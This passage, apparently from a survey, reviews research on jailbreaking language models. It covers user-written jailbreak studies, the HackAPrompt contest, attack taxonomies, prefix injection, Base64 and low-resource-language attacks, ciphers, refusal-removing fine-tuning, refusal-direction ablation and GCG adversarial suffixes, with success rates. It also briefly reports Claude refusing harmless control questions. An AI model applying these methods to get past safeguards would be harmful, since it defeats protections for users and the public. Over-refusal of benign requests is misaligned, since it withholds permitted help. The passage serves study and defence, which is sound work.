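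|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

Five jailbreaks succeeded more than 95% of the time on the March 2023 versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

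GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions when asked directly (the first column of figures), so by the usual definition there was nothing to jailbreak in those cases. It answered 97% of the direct questions about political lobbying but only 5% of those about illegal activity. The average jailbreak raised the rate for illegal activity to 52% and the best one raised it to 100%, which is much stronger evidence that jailbreaks work than the overall average is. Dolly refused so few questions that jailbreaks hardly changed its results.

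A jailbreak could even make a model less willing to answer. When one prompt gave GPT-3.5 a sexual role to play, the model declined to write campaign emails it would otherwise have written, because they were not part of the role.

On 6 November 2023 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5. The average success rate of the same 55 jailbreaks fell from 67% on the June version to 10%, and the best result fell from almost 100% to 48%. Without a jailbreak, the new version answered as many of the questions as before, so it had not become stricter about the questions themselves. When the researchers put some of the old jailbreaks in front of a simple sum, the new version refused to do the sum. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised jailbreak prompts.

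The safeguard was easy to weaken. Random typing errors in 5% of the words raised the jailbreaks' average success rate from 10% to 39%, and errors in 10% of the words raised the best result from 48% to 86%. Three jailbreaks from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time without any changes. The researchers also added three separate filters to the March version of GPT-3.5, but these lowered the average success rate by only two to nine percentage points.

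Other tests of shared prompts produced very different success rates. Liu and colleagues reported about 93% on ChatGPT for the two most effective of their ten types of prompt. Yu and colleagues tested their collection on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 with 161 requests of their own, and had people score each response from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer. If $Q$ is the set of requests, $N$ the number of responses to each one, and $s_{q,i}$ the score of response $i$ to request $q$, their two measures for a jailbreak were

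$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_{q,i} > 0], \qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \max_i s_{q,i}.$$

The first measure counts any response short of an outright refusal, even a useless one, as a success. The second, the worst-case score, averages the scores of the most harmful response to each request. Even by the lenient first measure, average success rates for the five categories of jailbreak tested were only 20% to 29%, and the worst-case scores were all below 1 out of 3.

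Yu and colleagues had no categories for legal or financial advice, which chatbots often gave freely, and they tested a broader range of jailbreaks than the 11 largest families. Either difference, or the choice of judge, could explain much of the gap. The two teams also disagreed about GPT-4, which Yu and colleagues found much harder to jailbreak than GPT-3.5. Shen and colleagues found no significant link between a jailbreak's length and its success, while Yu and colleagues found a weak but significant one.

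### Novices and contestants

People who post jailbreaks are unusually interested in them, so Yu and colleagues also recruited 92 volunteers, all of whom had used ChatGPT before. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10, and the researchers classed these as novices. Every volunteer tried to make GPT-3.5 write a believable fake news story, with as many attempts as they liked. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

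Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking for the story outright, and ChatGPT refused every time. Only 11 of the 46 more experienced volunteers tried this. The experienced group generally succeeded more often and got more detailed answers, and some novices never succeeded. But many novices did, and their methods were more varied, perhaps because they were not copying well-known prompts. Some novices claimed to need the story to protect someone, an approach missing from the 448 collected jailbreaks. Everyone who tried it got at least one detailed answer.

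Help from ChatGPT made no significant difference to people's best scores, though a study of this size could have missed a small effect. In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 766 of the volunteers' failed attempts, and 729 of the rewritten versions worked.

The study shows that a jailbreak did not require expertise, at least for this task and model. Fake news was a fairly easy test, however. In the researchers' own experiments with collected prompts, requests for misinformation drew more detailed answers than any other kind. The volunteers were also mostly young, and few rated themselves as highly skilled. (Studies in 2024 tested what experts could do over several turns of conversation.)

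*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest that offered prizes and attracted more than 2,800 people, who wrote over 600,000 prompts. Each of the ten challenges had a fixed instruction from the developer, such as one to translate a sentence into Spanish, with a space for the contestant's text. Contestants had to make the model output a set phrase or reveal a secret key. They could attack GPT-3, ChatGPT or FLAN-T5-XXL, an open-weight model from Google.

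Contestants solved nine of the challenges within days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis. Of the 41,596 prompts in official entries, 83% worked, compared with under 8% of the 560,161 that people tried on the practice page. Contestants had entered the prompts that had already worked for them, so the lower figure is a better guide to how often an attempt succeeded. The practice-page success rate was about the same for all three models.

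The organisers chose a harmless phrase so that a program could check the results and nobody would have to produce dangerous text. Safety training had not taught the models to refuse this phrase, so the contest mostly measured prompt injection. The scoring also affected which models people attacked. Attacks on ChatGPT earned double points, and contestants used it about five times as often as GPT-3, which the organisers had expected to be the most popular.

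Attacks often failed because ChatGPT added more words after the phrase. One team solved this with an input so long that ChatGPT had almost no room left to write. The trick was ingenious but of little use to anyone who wanted a long harmful answer. Inie and colleagues also questioned how much the contest's narrow goal had influenced people's strategies.

### Sorting the attacks

By the end of 2023 researchers had several competing lists of jailbreak techniques. Liu and colleagues sorted 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat into ten patterns of three types. In "pretending", the user changes the setting of the conversation, for example by inventing a character. In "attention shifting", the user turns the request into another task, such as completing a text or running a program. In "privilege escalation", the user claims special authority or invokes a special mode. The types overlapped, since prompts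 that claimed special authority often involved pretending as well. Prompts written as programs sometimes failed because ChatGPT explained the code instead of answering the question hidden in it.

Inie and colleagues counted 35 techniques, and Schulhoff and colleagues counted 29. These totals depend largely on how finely the researchers divided similar techniques. *SoK*, for instance, groups three of Liu and colleagues' patterns (playing a character, claiming a special mode and simulating a jailbroken model) under one heading, scenario framing.

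Rao and colleagues considered most such lists ad hoc and based theirs on the levels at which linguists analyse language:

- **Orthographic** attacks change the spelling, script or encoding of the text.
- **Lexical** attacks depend on particular words or strings.
- **Morpho-syntactic** attacks use sentence structure, for example by leaving a sentence for the model to finish.
- **Semantic** attacks work through plain meaning, as when a user tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions.
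- **Pragmatic** attacks depend on context, and include role play, persuasion and pleading.

They separately classified the attacker's aim as obtaining private information, producing harmful content, or just stopping the model from doing its job. One text could belong to several levels. DAN was a pragmatic attack, the most successful kind in their tests.

Rao and colleagues used a much broader definition of a jailbreak, which included any malicious input that made an application depart from its developer's task. Getting a Spanish translation program to translate into Hindi counted. They wrote 55 attacks on four tasks, such as translation and summarising, and combined 37 of them with 100 ordinary inputs each to make 3,700 test prompts. When people checked a sample of the results, they found that 27% to 58% of responses departed from the task, depending on the model, but only 11% to 20% gave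 the attacker what they wanted. OPT, a Meta model without instruction tuning, departed from the task most often but followed the attacker's instructions least often.

Automatic judges did poorly. Simple programmed checks and a GPT-4 judge agreed on only about 61% of responses, and some of the attacks fooled GPT-4 while it was judging them.

These lists describe the jailbreaks users wrote but don't explain why safety training failed to stop them. To find out, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt tested jailbreaks from Jailbreak Chat alongside some of their own in July 2023.

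## Explanations of why safety training fails

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety-trained models still answer some harmful requests: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. They then used these ideas to design new attacks, which is a harder test than explaining known jailbreaks.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but a jailbreak can create a conflict between them, which Wei and colleagues called "competing objectives", where refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or writing something that hardly ever follows the preceding text.

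In an attack that Wei and colleagues called prefix injection, the user tells the model how to begin its reply. For example, a user might ask for a joke from a chatbot that refuses to tell knock-knock jokes, and add that the reply must begin with "Knock, knock". The chatbot obeys the added instruction because it is harmless, and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions. A joke is then by far the most likely continuation, because almost nobody writes those words and then declines to go on. In Wei and colleagues' version, the required opening was an enthusiastic agreement to help. In a related attack, refusal suppression, they banned the apologies and stock words that refusals usually contain. DAN used the same weakness by surrounding the request with instructions and asking for answers that opened with the character's name.

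Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model can have abilities that no safety example touched. For instance, a chatbot trained to refuse a request using only English examples might comply when asked in Welsh. Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models probably learn to read it from the web, while safety training probably includes few requests written in it. Wei and colleagues also counted Morse code, synonyms for sensitive words and unusual output formats as examples of mismatched generalisation.

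The two hypotheses imply different fixes. Broader safety data should help with mismatched generalisation, but competing objectives would remain even if the data covered every kind of input.

### Thirty methods on three models

In April and May 2023, Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. These included the unchanged request as a control, several weakened versions of other attacks, and four popular role-play prompts from Jailbreak Chat.

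The researchers used two sets of requests. The smaller set had 32, half from OpenAI's own evaluation of GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data, so the companies had already identified these requests as harmful. GPT-4 wrote the larger set. The researchers removed near-duplicates and any requests that GPT-4 or Claude answered when asked directly, which left 317. They did not look at these requests until they had collected the responses.

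They labelled every response by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer on the right topic, or unclear, but did not check whether the answers were accurate. The table gives the share of the 32 requests that received a harmful answer.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 28% | 22% | 0% |
| Prefix injection with a neutral greeting | 3% | 6% | 0% |
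| Refusal suppression | 28% | 25% | 16% |
| Refusal suppression with the rules reversed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and reply | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Sensitive words split into pieces | 9% | 34% | 59% |
| Best of the four role-play prompts | 97% | 75% | 9% |
| Largest combination of techniques | 3% | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The most direct evidence for competing objectives comes from weakened versions of the attacks. A neutral greeting worked less well than an enthusiastic agreement, and rules that encouraged apologies worked less well than rules that banned them. If any odd instruction could distract a model from refusing, the weakened versions should have worked about as well as the originals. The numbers are small, though. On GPT-4 the agreement worked for seven requests and the greeting for two, and neither worked on Claude.

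The Base64 results are harder to interpret. On GPT-4, encoding only the request worked 9% of the time and encoding only the reply worked 6% of the time, compared with 34% for both together. Wei and colleagues concluded that the encoded request mattered more, but the difference is one request out of 32, and on Claude encoding only the reply worked more often. The large gain from encoding the reply as well as the request, from 9% to 34%, is better established. Wei and colleagues took this gain to mean that what a model has already written affects whether it refuses, which is also how prefix injection works. Base64, their leading example of mismatched generalisation, may therefore work partly because of competing objectives.

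On the 317 held-out requests, they ran only the three strongest attacks. The largest combination succeeded on 93% of requests for GPT-4 and 87% for Claude. At least one of the three succeeded on 96% for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. These last two figures apply to an attacker who can try all three attacks and keep the best result, as a determined user probably could.

Claude's results on role play show that targeted training could work against a particular kind of jailbreak. Wei and colleagues cited evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and wrote that all such attacks had a 0% success rate. Their table gives 0% for three of the four prompts but 9% for the other, which also asked for a rant. Under two of the prompts, Claude also refused a harmless control question that asked it to name a mythical creature. It had apparently learned to recognise the style of these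 prompts, which gave it little protection against split words or Base64.

These experiments could support the hypotheses only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their safety data and outsiders could not check whether it lacked encoded requests.

### Would larger models be safer?

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve either problem. For competing objectives, they pointed to the formula that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, which in outline maximises

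$$R - \beta D_{\text{KL}} + \gamma L_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the drift from the starting model, and $L_{\text{pre}}$ measures how well the model still predicts pretraining text. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights. Only $R$ can reward a refusal, while the other two terms keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. A larger model trained with the same formula faces the same trade-off. They suggested that developers might have to bring human values into pretraining itself.

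They argued that scale could worsen mismatched generalisation, because each new ability is one that safety training may not cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand Base64. Its replies to encoded requests were unclear 91% of the time, and it could not answer a harmless question in Base64 either. The strongest combined attacks included Base64 and failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo for the same reason. GPT-4 could read the encoding and sometimes obeyed the requests.

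The only direct evidence for the argument about abilities comes from comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, which differed in more than size. OpenAI had also changed the safety training, and GPT-4 resisted some older attacks much better. The success rate of one role-play prompt fell from 66% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0% on GPT-4. The argument from the formula is weaker. It establishes that a trade-off exists, but a developer can change the formula's weights, and the formula doesn't determine how many harmful answers must get through.

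Wei and colleagues also argued that safeguards must be as capable as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity. For example, a small filter model that cannot read Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it.

### The view from computer security

Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, had made a related argument in February 2023. They observed that a model that follows instructions well can do much of what a computer program does: store a piece of text under a name, join pieces together, carry out steps in order, and choose between steps depending on a condition. They therefore borrowed three methods that hackers use to get malicious programs past security software:

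- **Obfuscation** disguises the words that a filter looks for, for example with misspellings.
- **Payload splitting** breaks a request into harmless-looking parts and has the model put them together.
- **Virtualisation** builds up a fictional situation over several messages and makes the request inside it.

The researchers wrote 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product promotion, and tried them on OpenAI's models. Obfuscation and virtualisation got through every time. Payload splitting got through in 92% of the 12 scenarios that OpenAI's defences had blocked without an attack. The other 13, including every scam and product promotion, had got through unaltered. The test covered both the model's own refusals and OpenAI's separate filters on inputs and outputs, so it can't show how much of the failure came from safety training. OpenAI blocked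 many of the prompts after the researchers reported them, but modified versions still worked.

Kang and colleagues also argued that filtering inputs has a theoretical limit. In general, nobody can predict what a sufficiently complex program will do without running it, and they expected the same to be true of prompts. This is an analogy rather than a proof about chatbots, and developers could still run the model and check its reply before the user sees it.

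Wei and colleagues classed payload splitting as mismatched generalisation. They automated part of it by asking GPT-4 which words in a request a content filter should flag, then splitting those words.

### Rare languages and ciphers

If safety training does not generalize to unfamiliar kinds of text, a model should comply with a harmful request more often in a language that is rare on the internet than in English. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested this with 520 harmful requests in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They used Google Translate to translate each request into twelve languages, sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and translated the replies back into English. They added no other jailbreak text.

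GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. The researchers sorted the languages into groups of four by how much text exists in them, and counted a request as successful if GPT-4 complied with it in any language in the group. The success rate was 79% for the languages with the least text, 22% for the middle group and 11% for those with the most.

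Mismatched generalisation predicts this pattern, and the equal group sizes make the comparison fair. However, about two thirds of the replies in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, and the harmful answers were less detailed than those from a leading English role-play prompt, which succeeded 56% of the time. Yong and colleagues acknowledged that they had not established the cause, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how GPT-4 had learned these languages.

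In the same study, Wei and colleagues' Base64 attack now succeeded on only 0.2% of requests and prefix injection on 2.5%, although the requests were different from those in the original paper. OpenAI may have closed these particular gaps by training against both attacks in the meantime.

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) told a model that it was an expert in a cipher, explained the cipher, and showed it three harmful exchanges in that cipher. They then sent an encoded request and decoded the reply with a program. The requests covered 11 areas, such as crime and insults, and GPT-4 judged whether the replies were unsafe. With the most effective English cipher, 72.1% of GPT-4's replies were unsafe, compared with 23.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. As in Wei and colleagues' test, the more capable model was easier to attack.

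The researchers then changed parts of the prompt, using the requests about crime. Replacing the three harmful example exchanges with harmless ones cut unsafe replies from 68.3% to 2.0% in ASCII, a cipher that writes letters as numbers, but only from 55.3% to 39.7% in Morse code. A version that used no cipher, but told GPT-4 in plain English that it was communicating in one, produced unsafe replies 70.9% of the time with harmful examples and 1.0% with harmless ones.

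Encoding therefore explains at most part of the effect. The harmful examples mattered a great deal, perhaps because they set a pattern that the model continued, which is closer to competing objectives than to mismatched generalisation. Yuan and colleagues instead said that any instruction to leave ordinary language takes a model outside its safety training. That is a very broad reading of mismatched generalisation, since the text in the last experiment was ordinary English.

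Two smaller findings bear on the argument about scale. Ciphers the researchers invented did not work even with more than ten examples, which suggests that the ability to read a cipher letter by letter comes from pretraining. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave sensible replies to 96% of a small set of ASCII requests, and none were unsafe, so a model can gain an ability without also gaining the weakness.

### A proof that some prompt will work

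In April 2023, three months before Wei and colleagues' paper, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had tried to prove that safety training by itself can never be enough. They treated a model $P$ as a mixture of two sources of text,

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+,$$

where $P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes $\alpha$ very small. A prompt $s$ then changes the balance between the sources:

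$$\frac{\text{weight of } P_-}{\text{weight of } P_+} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Text that the bad source would be much more likely to write than the other source increases the bad source's weight. Suppose the bad source starts with weight $\alpha$, and each such sentence multiplies the ratio of its weight to the other's by about $e^{\beta}$. The two sources then have equal weight after roughly $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ sentences, and the bad one dominates after that. If $\alpha$ is one in a billion and $\beta$ is 5, about four sentences are enough. Making $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller adds fewer than two sentences.

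The theorem states this precisely. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the average score of the bad source is never above some negative number $\gamma$. Then for any small $\varepsilon$ there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, with a length of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

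sentences. Under further assumptions, a protective text from the developer makes the necessary prompt longer but does not rule it out. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker has to write more.

The conclusion assumes that the bad source has some weight, stays bad whatever the prompt, and remains distinguishable from the good one however long the prompt becomes. Wolf and colleagues pointed out that any model can be written as some mixture, but this does not show that a real chatbot contains two sources with these properties. The theorem also covers only the next sentence. An attacker cannot draw text from $P_-$ directly, so the existence of a prompt does not mean that anyone can find it.

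To test the theory, they trained a copy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for the bad source. When they fed the copy's sentences to the original model, it became disagreeable after about three, close to the number they had estimated from their formula. A protective text delayed the change by about one sentence. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it tested only disagreeableness, which is very different from giving instructions for a crime.

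Wolf and colleagues also estimated $\beta$ to be five times larger for the safety-trained model than for the version that was only pretrained. If that holds generally, safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with the right text. They left this as a conjecture.

The theory explains role play and long, DAN-like prompts better than it explains Base64, since an encoded request doesn't resemble the writing of a badly behaved character. It also doesn't imply that length alone helps, and the studies of user-written jailbreaks found little or no link between a prompt's length and its success.

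### How easily further training removes refusals

Researchers also studied refusal by changing the model itself, which is not jailbreaking in the usual sense but can show how deeply safety training has altered a model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Llama 2 chat model small amounts of further training. OpenAI sold this as a service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so customers could do it without seeing the weights. The researchers then sent the models 330 harmful requests covering 11 prohibited uses, and GPT-4 judged the responses. The table shows the change in the share of responses that received the highest harmfulness score.

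| Further training | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 chat (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none harmful | 0% to 87.3% | 0% to 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Another set of examples trained the model to be obedient by giving it a new identity and having it answer innocent requests with a fixed phrase of agreement. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of these examples. Adding refusals to the training data helped but did not restore the original behaviour. After training on 100 harmful examples and 100 refusals, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the most harmful kind of answer 23% of the time.

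Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes fairly superficial changes. Ten examples could hardly have taught the models how to help with 11 kinds of misuse, so the models must already have had the knowledge. Training on ordinary instructions also weakened refusal, even when nobody intended it to. This fits the competing objectives explanation, because the training rewarded helpfulness, but it also fits a simpler one, in which further training gradually overwrites whatever it does not reinforce. Qi and colleagues mentioned both possibilities, and their experiments do not distinguish between them.

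### Safety in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (June 2024) described this superficiality more exactly. It compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Google's open-weight Gemma models with versions that had only been pretrained, and found that safety training mainly affected the first few tokens of a reply. A model that opens with an apology goes on to refuse, but if something makes it begin without refusing, the rest of its reply is much like that of a model without safety training. The paper also found that limiting how much further training could change the opening tokens made refusals harder to remove.

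Shallow safety training explains why prefix injection works, and why a handful of examples with an agreeable opening could undo so much of that training. This explanation is consistent with Wei and colleagues' view that a model tends to continue whatever it has begun, but it differs from theirs, at least in emphasis, on the cause. They thought the conflict between safety and the model's other goals was built into the training objective, whereas a developer could correct shallow training.

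There is some evidence that training in stages can extend the effect of safety training beyond the first words of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports how strongly this method suppressed unsafe text at each position in a reply. Across three models, average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for a standard method. The models also became more resistant to attacks that supply the first words of the reply.

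A model that has started on a harmful answer still seems to register that the answer is harmful. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that normally opens a chatbot's turn at different points in a reply and examined the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart as the reply went on, but the model did not act on this information without the inserted marker.

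### A direction for refusal

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes how researchers averaged the activations for harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction $r$ in that space. They then removed this direction from every activation $x$:

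$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top} x),$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions now produced unsafe answers. Adding $r$ instead made them refuse harmless instructions. The method needs white-box access.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of questions that are too vague. It found a different direction for each, but steering a model along any of them had much the same effect. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal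 but left the representation of harmfulness in place.

A refusal direction is a mechanism compatible with either of Wei and colleagues' hypotheses. Evidence that models represent harm separately from refusal is more informative. If a model represents a request as harmful but answers anyway, something has overridden or bypassed the refusal, as competing objectives would suggest. Mismatched generalisation could take two forms. The model might fail to represent the harm in an unfamiliar kind of text, or it might represent the harm without having learned to refuse there. Checking whether models represent encoded requests as harmful would help to distinguish these cases.

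### Combining weak attacks

Shida, Imai and Kansa revisited mismatched generalisation in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (April 2026). They tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had trained to reason about safety before answering and to rank a developer's instructions above a user's. They combined three familiar techniques: asking for good and bad answers side by side, giving the model an expert role, and having it rate its own confidence. They reported that attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time with a single technique and 71.4% with all three.

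Those percentages correspond to one and five of the seven categories of harm tested, so they rest on very few cases. The side-by-side technique was the only one the researchers tested on its own. Combining it with the confidence rating reached five categories, and adding the expert role did not increase that number.

Shida and colleagues presented the result as support for mismatched generalisation, because safety training had covered each technique but not the combination. But they explained it by saying that several demands at once overload the model's reasoning and leave too little of it for safety. This is a competing explanation, and they did not measure overload. Wei and colleagues had already found in 2023 that combinations were the strongest attacks, and had explained this without overload.

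Wei and colleagues could only send text to GPT-4 and Claude, and they left open whether someone with a model's weights could find stronger jailbreaks. By the end of July 2023, another group had used the gradients of open-weight models to compute suffixes that also worked on commercial chatbots.

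## Attacks found by optimisation

In June 2023 the best automatic methods for attacking text models hardly worked on safety-trained chatbots. By the end of July a new method had bypassed the safety training of one open-weight chatbot on nearly every request, and the strings it computed often worked on ChatGPT too.

### Why the early text attacks failed

Carlini and colleagues tried two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on GPT-2 and Vicuna. Both attacks targeted only the start of the reply, because a model that began with harmful text usually went on to write more of it. ARCA, the stronger method, worked far more often on GPT-2 than on Vicuna when its tokens came after the user's question. The gap was similar when they came before the question, with success rates of 67% on GPT-2 and 6% on Vicuna.

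Safety training may not explain the gap on its own. ARCA succeeded on LLaMA, a related model without safety training, 61% of the time when its tokens came after the question but only 2% of the time when they came before it. The attack did just as badly on LLaMA as on the safety-trained model when the tokens came first.

The test cases that exposed the attacks as weak came from a brute-force search on GPT-2, a small model that takes little compute to run. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" after almost any earlier text, but it may close a bracket instead if the earlier text opened one. The researchers put huge numbers of short strings in front of words like this and noted continuations that appeared about once in a million tries. They then tested whether each attack could find any string that produced the same rare continuation.

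ARCA solved only 11% of these puzzles, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution. GBDA solved 3%, and 10% with the larger token limit.

Models were easier to attack through pictures than through text because pixels, unlike tokens, can change in tiny steps. In the models the researchers attacked, one network turns the picture into lists of numbers like those that represent tokens, and the language model reads them alongside the user's words. An attacker can therefore follow the gradient from the reply back to the pixels, and the picture's lists of numbers don't have to match those of any real word.

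This attack worked every time on all four models tested. LLaVA needed changes to the picture at most about a third as large as the others did. In one example, a model asked for a vile letter to a neighbour wrote a mild one, but it wrote a stream of abuse when the prompt included an adversarial picture. LLaVA and Mini GPT-4, another of the four, were built on Vicuna, a chatbot that had withstood the text attacks but failed once the attacker could optimise smoothly.

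The judge only searched replies for particular toxic words, so it counted an attack as a success when Vicuna swore at the user, said it was joking and offered to help. Although this test was crude, attacks using pictures succeeded far more often than attacks using text, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text optimiser would break text-only chatbots too.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

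A month later, Zou, Wang, Carlini and colleagues (2023) confirmed the conjecture in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, using a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and computes an adversarial suffix to put after it. The attacker first chooses a target opening for the reply, which agrees to the request and repeats it. For a chatbot that refuses to tell knock-knock jokes, this might be "Sure, here is a knock-knock joke". Let $x_{1:n}$ be the whole input, including the suffix, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ the $H$ tokens of the target opening. GCG looks for the suffix that minimises

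$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^{\star}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1}).$$

This loss falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its reply with the target opening rather than something else, such as an apology. It does not depend on the rest of the reply. Like prefix injection, GCG relies on the model continuing as it began, but it computes a string that makes an agreeable opening likely, whereas prefix injection asks the model for one.

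Zou and colleagues chose a target that repeats the request in the opening of the reply, to keep the reply on topic. They thought a single word of agreement would be too easy to obtain, because the suffix could change the subject to something harmless. A complete harmful answer would be too specific, because it would fit only one request and many other answers would also satisfy the attacker.

To search for a suffix made of discrete tokens, GCG repeats three steps:

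1. It computes the gradient once, which gives an estimate for every possible token swap at every position in the suffix. The swaps with the best estimates go on a shortlist.
2. It picks a random sample of swaps from the shortlist.
3. It runs the model on each sampled version of the suffix, measures the true loss, and keeps the version with the lowest.

The gradient narrows the search to a manageable number of candidates, and measuring those candidates exactly corrects the gradient's errors. HotFlip had relied on gradient estimates alone. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, measured its candidates exactly but considered swaps at only one position in each round. Considering every position takes no more computation if the number of candidates stays the same, and Zou and colleagues found that it worked much better.

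To make a suffix universal, the attacker adds up the losses for several requests. Adding up the losses for several models as well makes the suffix more likely to transfer.

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on Vicuna and Llama 2 with requests from AdvBench, a test set they wrote for the purpose. The table shows how often each method got the model to try to comply, first with a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, then with one suffix on 100 requests not used to build it.

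| Method | Vicuna-7B, separate suffixes | Vicuna-7B, one suffix | Llama 2 chat (7B), separate suffixes | Llama 2 chat (7B), one suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 4% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 11% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 95% | 98% | 45% | 35% |
| GCG | 99% | 98% | 56% | 84% |

Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success, and by that measure the older AutoPrompt did almost as well as GCG on Vicuna. The sudden change since June was therefore probably due in large part to the choice of goal, since Carlini and colleagues had required a particular toxic phrase. GCG's advantage was larger on harder tasks. When the goal was to make Vicuna output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%. On Llama 2, the figures were 57% and 3%.

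On Llama 2, GCG's universal suffix did far better than the suffixes built for single requests, which is surprising because a suffix that only has to work on one request should be easier to find. The universal figure comes from just one suffix, and later studies found that GCG's results vary greatly between runs, so the high figure may have been luck.

### Suffixes that worked on commercial chatbots

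Zou and colleagues next built universal suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna, and another using both Vicuna and Guanaco, a second open-weight chatbot. They added these suffixes to 388 new requests and sent them to commercial models, including the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Claude 1 (Instant) | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
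| Asking for an agreeable opening | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Best suffix built on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
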